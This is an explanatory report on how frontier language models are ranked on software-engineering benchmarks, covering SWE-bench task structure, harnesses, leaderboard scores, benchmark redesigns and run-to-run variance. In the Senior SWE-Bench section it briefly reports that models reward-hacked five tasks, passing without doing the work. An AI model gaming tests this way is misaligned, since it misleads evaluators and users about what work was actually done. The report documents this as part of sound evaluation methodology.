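# How Much Frontier Language Models Differ in Software Engineering, and How They Are Compared

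## What exactly is compared when models are ranked on software engineering?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and computer code and uses them to produce new text and code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies sell such models to software developers, who use them to fix bugs, add features and, increasingly, do whole jobs with little supervision. To compare the models, researchers and testing firms run them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set way of grading, and rank them by the share of tasks they complete. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them when choosing one. People use these rankings to judge whether the two or three best models differ from one another, and whether they differ from all the models below them. The answers to both questions depend on what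 a benchmark score measures.

### One task from start to finish

Requests is a popular Python library that programs use to fetch things from the web. One of its users filed a public bug report, called an issue, on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. Another program had passed Requests the web command GET as raw bytes, which Python writes as b'GET'. When a line in the library converted the bytes to text, it kept the b and the quotation marks as part of the word. Requests sent the garbled command and got back a "404 Not Found" error. The user wasn't sure whether Requests or the other program was at fault.

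A developer later repaired the bug in a pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and merge. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this repair and 2,293 others into a benchmark. Each task consists of the issue text, the codebase as it stood just before the repair, the human repair (the "gold patch") and the tests that the developer added or changed along with it. The agent gets only the issue text and the old codebase. The evaluator puts the codebase into a container, an isolated software environment with everything the code needs to run. A badly set up environment makes tests fail whatever the agent does, so *SWE-rebench* (2025), a later collection in the same format, also records the exact version of every library that the code depends on.

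*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full log of a ten-command attempt at the Requests bug by OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo. The agent searched for a file called sessions.py, found two, judged one to be left over from the build process and opened the other. It saw only the first 100 of the file's 671 lines, so it searched for the name of the faulty function and jumped to line 428. There it inserted a check that properly decodes the request's command if it arrives as bytes. Then it wrote a short script that sent a request with b'GET' to a test website, ran the script, got the status code for success, deleted the script and entered "submit".

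The agent submitted a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. This one added three lines, one of them a comment. A separate program then applied the patch to the codebase and ran tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must still pass, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

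The agent's Requests patch passed the tests. The human developer had replaced the faulty call with a helper function already in the library, while the agent wrote its own code to do the same thing. The tests cannot detect such duplication, which Yang and colleagues point out could make the code harder to maintain.

Since the agent doesn't know the tests, it has to judge for itself when it is done, and it can be wrong. Anthropic reported in an early 2025 engineering post that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often treated a task as solved when it had failed. Some of the failed fixes were superficial, while others solved the problem but did not match what the tests expected. Evaluators try to reduce the second kind of failure with instructions. For example, Epoch AI tells the model in its *SWE-bench Verified* prompt not to modify the tests, because a model that renames a method while tidying up the code would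 fail the original tests.

### The model and everything around it

GPT-4 Turbo produced text requesting a file, and a separate program called a harness, in this case SWE-agent, carried out the request and added the result to the model's next input. Some sources call the harness a "scaffold". The "evaluation harness" is a different program, which runs the hidden tests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as "a model plus a harness", and a coding agent is a model and harness working on a codebase.

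Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write the same idea as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness, and they split H into six parts. All six have a counterpart in the Requests example:

- The observation interface is the viewer that showed 100 lines at a time.
- The context manager shrank every output older than the last five to a single line, to keep the model's input short.
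- The control loop asked for one thought and one command per turn until the agent submitted.
- The action interface offered the search, open and edit commands.
- The state store kept the record of the session and the changed files.
- The verification layer rejected edits with broken syntax and enforced a budget of $4 per task, at which point SWE-agent submitted whatever was there.

Each of these is a choice. Harnesses also vary widely in size. mini-SWE-agent, a research harness, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness.

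Settings are also part of what is compared. Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before and between actions. On the Requests bug, a high setting might lead a model to look for an existing helper function, while a low one might send it straight to line 428. Higher effort usually costs more money and takes more time. Step limits, time limits and budget also matter. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses the word "configuration" for one model in one harness with one fixed set of settings, run on one set of tasks. Running a configuration again with nothing changed is a rerun.

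A configuration's pass rate, also known as pass@1 or resolve rate, is the share of tasks it completes on the first attempt. The Requests bug belongs to SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, of which GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent resolved 54, or 18.0%. Evaluators now often run each task several times and average the results, so a task passed in two of three attempts counts as two thirds. Differences between pass rates are stated in percentage points, or points, so 20% is two points above 18%.

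### What a row on a leaderboard scores

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks with a plain Linux command line in place of SWE-agent's tools. It resolved 11.0% of them, compared with 18.0% using SWE-agent. The model was the same in both runs, so each score describes GPT-4 Turbo with a particular set of tools rather than the model alone.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that leaderboards rank entries by model name, while the harness is undisclosed, varies between rows, or is silently assumed to be constant. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects nine entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%, and the lowest came from Claude Code, the harness built by the model's own developer. Different organisations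 built the nine harnesses, and some may have tuned theirs to this benchmark, so the spread probably overstates the difference an ordinary user would notice. Gorinova and colleagues conclude that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems, not two models. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) likewise argues that evaluations should treat the model and harness as a single unit.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index of coding agents, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states that "each public row is an agent variant, not a model". The same model at two levels of reasoning effort gets two rows. A row's score also depends on events that have little to do with programming skill, because an attempt scores zero if it crashes, runs out of time, or ends because the model or its provider refuses the task on safety grounds.

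The SWE-bench maintainers added a leaderboard view in which every model runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. This makes the rows far easier to compare, but each row still scores a model combined with a harness rather than the model alone. The maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how a model issues commands.

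A leaderboard row would still be a good stand-in for the model it names if harnesses and settings changed scores by only a point or two while the choice of model changed them by twenty. Whether this is so has to be measured, and the answer may differ between the top of the table, where gaps are small, and further down.

### From short functions to long jobs

The tasks used to compare models have changed a lot in a few years. Early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval gave a model a self-contained problem with a solution of a few lines, so the harness mattered little. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, uses codebases that average 438,000 lines. To build it, Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue, changed the tests and turned at least one test from fail to pass. The average fix changes only about 33 lines, so much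 of the difficulty is in finding them. The first models tested could not explore the codebase. A keyword search picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in one go. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-agent resolved 12.5% the next year, with a stronger model and a harness that let it explore. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human developers had checked for fairness. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. The developers estimated that over 90% of those tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and newer benchmarks have more demanding tasks. SWE-bench Pro covers four programming languages in its 731 public tasks, but OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis launched its index in May 2026 and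 by November had replaced or revised all three of its component tests. One of them now grades changes to real projects by whether a maintainer would merge them.

### What would count as a substantial difference

"Substantial" can mean at least three things here, and a gap may qualify in one sense and fail in another.

In the least demanding sense, two models differ if the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. Models do not produce the same output every time, so a rerun gives a slightly different score. Liu and Han ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and one small model in mini-SWE-agent passed 15 tasks the first time and 13 the second, a difference of more than four percentage points. If two different models scored four points apart on those tasks after one run each, we couldn't tell which was better.

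A gap can also be larger than chance and still belong to one particular test set-up. So a stricter sense is that it survives a change of harness and of benchmark. Three of Liu and Han's models show both possibilities. Each number is the count of tasks passed out of 45 in one run:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
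| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |

The lower two models tie in Claude Code, but HY4-Preview leads the other by an average of ten points in mini-SWE-agent and trails it by ten in OpenCode. Some of that reversal may be chance, since there are only 45 tasks, but results from one harness aren't enough to name a winner between them. Claude Opus 5.5's worst run beats the best run of either rival by nine tasks, whichever harness is used. These 45 tasks can't establish whether that lead would hold on another benchmark.

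The remaining sense is that the gap matters to someone choosing a model. This depends on the chooser as much as on the models. With enough tasks and reruns, a tester could confirm a gap of half a point, but hardly anyone would switch models for it. A model that scores 95% fails half as often as one that scores 90%, which matters a lot to a team that has to find and fix each failure, even though the gap looks small.

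Pass rates also leave out most of what a buyer spends in money and time. Vats and Golev list cost per solved task, time to completion and the amount of supervision an agent needs. In their tests, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in a harness called Goose and 50% in OpenCode, but in OpenCode it used about forty times as many tokens (the units of text by which vendors bill) per solved task. Someone who subscribes to a finished coding product gets both the model and its harness, so a lead that disappears in another harness still benefits that buyer. The same lead may be worth nothing to a company that plans to put the model into its own harness.

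## How far apart do the leading models score?

Since September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly scored within seven points of each other on software engineering benchmarks. The gap between those two and other developers' models is two points on one set of tasks and more than forty on another, and much of that variation comes from how evaluators choose and score the tasks.

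### The newest scores

Each company sells several models at once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, alongside cheaper models called Sol. Google's Gemini 4 models include Argon and Carbon. The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and the Kimi K3 family.

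FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of 132 changes to open-source projects. Its maker, the coding-agent company Cognition, gives credit only for changes that a project's maintainers would merge. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports the company's own runs, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the tasks independently on the same day. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks, and its results come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* and the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Version 4.1 keeps the same tasks but updates the programs that check the answers. For SWE-bench Pro, R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures, while Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists runs by the benchmark's maker. The Coding Agent Index scores come from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026).

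| Benchmark | Model | Score | Harness, effort | Evaluator, date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | Stirrup, max | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42% | Stirrup, max | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (open-weight) | 28% | Stirrup, max | Artificial Analysis, 27 Oct |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | Best effort level | Cognition, 27 Oct |
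| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | mini-SWE-agent | Artificial Analysis, Nov or later |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.2% | mini-SWE-agent, high | Artificial Analysis, Nov or later |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 64.1% | mini-SWE-agent, max | Artificial Analysis, Nov or later |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% ± 3.1 | Claude Code, max | Snorkel AI, autumn |
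| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% ± 2.8 | Codex, max | Snorkel AI, autumn |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 41.8% ± 3.2 | Claude Code, max | Snorkel AI, autumn |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | Developer's own figure | Anthropic, June |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | Developer's own figure | OpenAI, by June |
| SWE-bench Pro | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | mini-SWE-agent | Scale Labs, undated |
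| Coding Agent Index | GPT-6 Astra | 62 | Codex, max | Artificial Analysis, 9 Sept |
| Coding Agent Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | Claude Code, max | Artificial Analysis, 9 Sept |

The harness for Artificial Analysis's Terminal-Bench runs comes from one of the firm's posts, which the newsletter The Code archived.

The SWE-bench Pro rows are the oldest. Scale's leaderboard has none of the late-2026 models, and its top entry, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, can't be compared with Anthropic's 80.0% because the scores come from separately run tests. The largest gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the table is the 21 points between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of that gap is due to age, since GPT-5.5 dates from April and Fable 5 from June. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 days after Fable 5.

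The table has no row for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding and says that the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Artificial Analysis ranks it first on its Intelligence Index, a general measure in which coding has a quarter of the weight. But it isn't among the top three on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is part of that index, so it must have scored 64.1% or less there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that for most purposes it would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

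Similarly, OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found no change on the Coding Agent Index when both models ran in Codex at max effort. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about codebases. Artificial Analysis had also replaced DeepSWE, an older benchmark in the Coding Agent Index, with FrontierCode 2.0, so the 62 reported in September shouldn't be taken as GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

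The top scores on leaderboards for a single programming language are close together. On the Kotlin project's own benchmark, updated on 20 November, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code resolved 75.3% of tasks, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra in Codex 70.7%, all at high effort. The seventh-place entry resolved 68.0%.

### One benchmark in two versions

When Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, it published scores for eight models on both the new version and the previous one, 1.1. Each score is for the reasoning effort at which the model did best.

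| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) | −26.5 |
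| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) | −24.6 |

The first- and eighth-place models are 10.7 points apart on version 1.1 and 27.8 points apart on version 2.0. On version 2.0, Opus 5.5 scores more than two and a half times as high as Kimi K3, while the version 1.1 scores are close enough that one could reasonably call all eight models similar.

Nearly two thirds of the extra spread came from the gap between second and third place, which grew from 3.3 points on the old version to 14.2 on the new one. The top two stayed close, with their gap growing from 1.3 points to 2.7. Cognition's own SWE-2 lost 26.1 points and dropped from third to sixth, so the company didn't design a test that favors its own model.

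The reason the models' scores moved apart is harder to identify, because Cognition changed several things at once. The new tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, the requirements that a change must meet to get any credit. The reference solutions also change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Any of these differences could have lowered the weaker models' scores more than those of the top two. Harnesses may also matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition ran models on the older version in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent.

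Artificial Analysis ran the models independently, all in the same harness, Stirrup. Opus 5.5 still came first and GPT-6 Astra was four points behind, so the top of Cognition's table holds up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, compared with 19.3% in Cognition's table, though Artificial Analysis tested a version labelled 1017 and the harness may also have differed. Artificial Analysis also tested two models that Cognition left out, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both scored 42%, level with GPT-6 Astra. Cognition listed only one model per company, which makes second place look more isolated than it is. The 14-point drop after GPT-6 Astra separates two companies from the others, and each of the two has more than one model above the drop.

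### Why the spread depends on the benchmark

Some arithmetic explains a good deal of this. Take two models, A and B, on a benchmark of n tasks. The gap between their pass rates is

gap = (tasks only A completes − tasks only B completes) / n

Tasks that both models complete, or that both fail, don't change the difference in how many tasks the models complete, but they do add to the total number of tasks, n. The more of these tasks a benchmark has, the smaller the gap between the models' scores looks.

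Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks: 12 routine repairs, five changes to a large codebase, and three jobs beyond any current model. Models A, B and C all complete the 12 repairs and all fail the three hardest jobs. Of the five codebase changes, A completes five, B four and C one. An evaluator could report these same abilities in several ways:

| What the evaluator reports | A | B | C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
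| All 20 tasks, pass or fail | 85% | 80% | 65% | 20 |
| The 8 tasks left after dropping the routine repairs | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 50 |
| All 20 tasks, with fuller instructions | 85% | 80% | 80% | 5 |
| Only the 5 codebase changes, pass or fail | 100% | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Only the 5 codebase changes, credit per check | 100% | 96% | 84% | 16 |

The third row assumes that C failed three of its codebase changes because it wrote its own helper functions. New code in the project is supposed to reuse the existing ones, but the instructions didn't mention this. When they do, C passes those three tasks and ties with B. In the last row, each change has ten checks and every failed attempt misses two of them, so a failure still earns 80% of the credit. A's lead over C ranges from 5 to 80 points across the table, although the models are the same in every row.

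Real benchmarks go through the first of these changes whenever old tasks become too easy. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed scores for models in a single harness called Terminus 2. The top eight fell within 6.4 points, which is fewer than six of the 89 tasks. By then the benchmark was close to saturation, the state in which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some agent had solved every task in it. The same eight models are 45.7 points apart on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0:

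| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Vals AI) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Snorkel AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.2% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.3% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra score nearly the same in the left column but 21 points apart in the right. Not all of this difference is due to the tasks. In the right column, the Anthropic and OpenAI models ran in their makers' own harnesses, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in mini-SWE-agent. But the gap between models also grows when each model keeps the same harness. On Snorkel AI's two leaderboards, GPT-6 Astra in Codex beat Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code by 3.6 points on version 2.1 and by 13.7 on version 4.0.

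The new tasks may not stay hard for long. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July, the best agent passed about 34% of its tasks, and the announcement said that many older tasks had become saturated. Version 4.0 removed eight of the 3.0 tasks and revised 20. Opus 5.5, released in September, passes nearly two thirds of the remaining tasks.

Very hard tasks hide differences too, because all the models fail most of them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported scores on the 50 hardest tasks in the benchmark's first version. Claude Opus 4.8 got 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 but led by only about seven points. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode when it came out in June, about 16 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

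A smaller gap in points can accompany a larger ratio of failures. In Anthropic's June figures, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (95.0% to 88.6%) and by 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro (80.0% to 69.2%). But Opus 4.8 failed 2.3 times as many tasks as Fable 5 on Verified and only 1.5 times as many on Pro. The failure ratio is less reliable than the gap in points, because near the top of a benchmark a few faulty tasks can make up a large share of the failures.

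### Instructions and scoring rules

Cognition argues that most coding benchmarks measure how well a model follows a long, careful specification. It cites a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that requires building a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The instructions list which functions to cover and which to leave out, name the NetworkX release the result must match, and require it to run at least 5,000 times as fast. Developers rarely give colleagues such complete instructions. They expect a colleague to notice that the bug in one function also exists in a neighbouring one, or that the project already has a helper for the job. FrontierCode omits such details from its instructions and grades whether the agent dealt with them anyway.

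Artificial Analysis's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this argument. The model ranks first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a fully specified benchmark, with 67%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which leaves more to judgement, the firm names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best open-weight model, at 28%. The firm also counts Kimi as open-weight, so Kimi can score no higher than 28% there, which puts it at least 18 points behind the leader.

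Still, full instructions alone don't make models score alike. Snorkel AI's 23 entries for Terminal-Bench 4.0 range from 11.2% to 64.8%. MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI, is specified even more tightly. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original any number of times and must reproduce its output exactly. In June 2026, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year before would have scored only about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. By that June, Claude Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. A fully specified job separates models if it is long enough. The specification hides differences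 in judgement, but models may differ in other ways.

Scoring rules also widen or narrow the gaps between scores. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so a program that passes 99% of them gets no credit. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains that FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to an attempt that fails any blocking check and between 70% and 100% to one that passes them all. Two patches that differ in a single blocking check can therefore score 70 or more points apart.

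The scoring rule can greatly change the gap between two models, even when the patches stay the same. Senior SWE-Bench gives each model three tries at each of 100 harder engineering tasks and reports two solve rates. The basic rate only requires code that behaves correctly, while the "tasteful" rate also requires that the code isn't bloated and follows the project's practices. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports a basic rate of 62.1% for Claude Opus 5 and describes it as a 40% improvement on Claude Opus 4.8. That implies about 44% for the older model and a gap of about 18 points. Under the tasteful rule, Opus 5 scored 34.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 30.5%, a gap of 4.2 points.

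### A tie and two reversals

Opus 5 also clearly led its closest rivals on the basic rate, but in July it tied for first on the tasteful rate, which decides the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each solved 33 of 95 tasks. Ehrenberg had removed five others that models had reward-hacked, meaning they passed without doing the work. The three-way tie looked suspicious, so he checked it and concluded that it was a coincidence.

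Each of the three models solved 33 tasks, but not the same 33. At least one model solved 55 of the tasks. Of those, all three solved 13, exactly two solved 18, and only one solved 24. Some of this difference must be luck, since a rerun of one model wouldn't solve exactly the same tasks either. Still, a team with access to all three could in principle have solved 55 tasks, compared with 33 using any one of them. Snorkel AI later listed different scores for the three models on the same benchmark, with Opus 5.5 at 39.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 36.8% and Fable 5.1 at 34.7%.

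Two models sometimes rank in a different order on different benchmarks. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 73.2% to 68.5% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, with both models run in the Terminus 2 harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.7 led by 87.6% to 82.6% in figures that Digital Applied (2026) gathered that month. A reader who saw only one of these tables would have found a clear winner, ahead by about five points. The SWE-bench Verified comparison is weaker because Anthropic reported the score for its own model, while Vals AI measured GPT-5.5. Developers can choose a harness and settings that suit their model, which may account for some of Opus 4.7's lead.

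A reversal from September avoids this problem, since Artificial Analysis ran both models itself, in Codex. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 56% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37%. The four-point difference on DeepSWE could be chance, so the newer model may not be worse at those tasks, but its 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 did not carry over to DeepSWE.

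The date of a comparison can matter as much as the benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that lead in June. By the end of July, Fable 5 shared first place on Senior SWE-Bench with two newer models. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, scores rise from 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 (late May) to 53.9% for Opus 5 (July) and 64.8% for Opus 5.5 (September), a gain of 41 points in under four months. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released 19 days apart, differ by 6.6 points. If one company's new model is compared with another company's model from a few months earlier, the gap will mostly reflect their release dates.

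### The distance to open-weight models

The leading models score almost the same on easy tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with three runs per task. At the start of September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led with 58 of 63 successful runs, or 92%. The open-weight Kimi K3 had one fewer success, or 90%. Kimi K3 also scores close to the best models on DeepSWE. *Kimi K3*, the developer's page about the model, cites 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent from the official leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis got 68% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. These two results come from different harnesses and evaluators, so the comparison is rough.

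Results are very different on Cognition's newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, where Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%. In Artificial Analysis's runs, the best open-weight model was 18 points behind Opus 5.5. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, the gap between Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 is 23 points. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because both models ran in Claude Code at max effort. The gap is smaller on Senior SWE-Bench, where the best open-weight model in July, MiniMax M3, had a tasteful solve rate of 21.1%, 13.6 points below the three leaders.

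Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has closed the gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends partly on whether it counts as open-weight. It led Terminal-Bench 4.0, but in October its developer had not yet released the weights, so nobody could download it. Artificial Analysis counted it as open-weight and put the gap on its general Intelligence Index at 12 points. The gap was 26 points if only models with released weights were counted. It had been 3 points in the previous version of the index, which used an easier mix of tests.

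The closed models' lead looks shorter when measured in time. GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August and scores 41.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Fable 5, released nine weeks earlier, scores 44.5%, a difference within the margins of error. GLM-5.3 also beats GPT-5.6 Sol, from late June, by more than four points. On this benchmark, an open-weight model was therefore about two months behind the best closed ones, although two months were enough for a difference of more than 20 points. The pattern looks similar on Senior SWE-Bench, where MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3 both outscored Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model of the previous generation. MiniMax M3's output cost $0.09 per task, compared with $2.53 for Opus 4.7. A team satisfied with last spring's best model could switch to an open-weight one and lose little, at least on tasks like these.

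## How large must a gap be before it is more than chance?

On the 132 tasks of FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points and Kimi K3 by about 28. Chance affects both gaps in two ways. First, an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, and averaging over more attempts at each task reduces this variation. Second, the scores depend on which tasks Cognition picked. Some models would have done better and others worse on 132 other tasks of the same kind, and only adding tasks reduces this effect.

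### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks under the same settings. They ran three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two simple harnesses and at two temperatures, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of the next token. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts.

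The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, roughly the distance of a typical run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Qwen3-32B in one harness scored 21.4% in its worst run and 26.4% in its best, so a comparison of two single runs could show a five-point improvement even if the model had not changed.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model pick the most likely token every time, but the scores varied about as much as before. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic depends on details such as how a server groups its requests, and one changed token can lead an agent to act differently. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, splits long lists into pages. The two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. In one, the model then planned to search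 for the relevant class, searched a single file, and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory, and passed.

These models are well behind today's best, whose scores seem steadier but still vary. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran several closed models three times each on its benchmark of 32 web applications, which agents extend request by request. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, which is too little to show which model is better.

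Liu and Han counted the tasks whose outcome flips between two runs. On their 45 hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13%. On the 445 easier tasks, a rerun of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flipped only 6 to 8%. This lower rate is expected, because a task that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails seldom flips.

### At least once, or every time

An average pass rate hides how a model's successes are spread over its attempts. Suppose two models both average 60%. One always passes the same 60% of the tasks and never passes the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. Two further metrics tell them apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts,

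pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages pass@3 and pass^3 over its tasks. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt therefore scores 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% on pass@3 and 0.6³ = 21.6% on pass^3. A perfectly consistent model, which always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, scores 60% on both.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate both metrics from recorded runs. If a model passed a task in six of ten runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. Four of these contain no success and 20 contain only successes, so the estimates are 116/120 = 96.7% for pass@3 and 20/120 = 16.7% for pass^3. Another ten runs would give somewhat different numbers.

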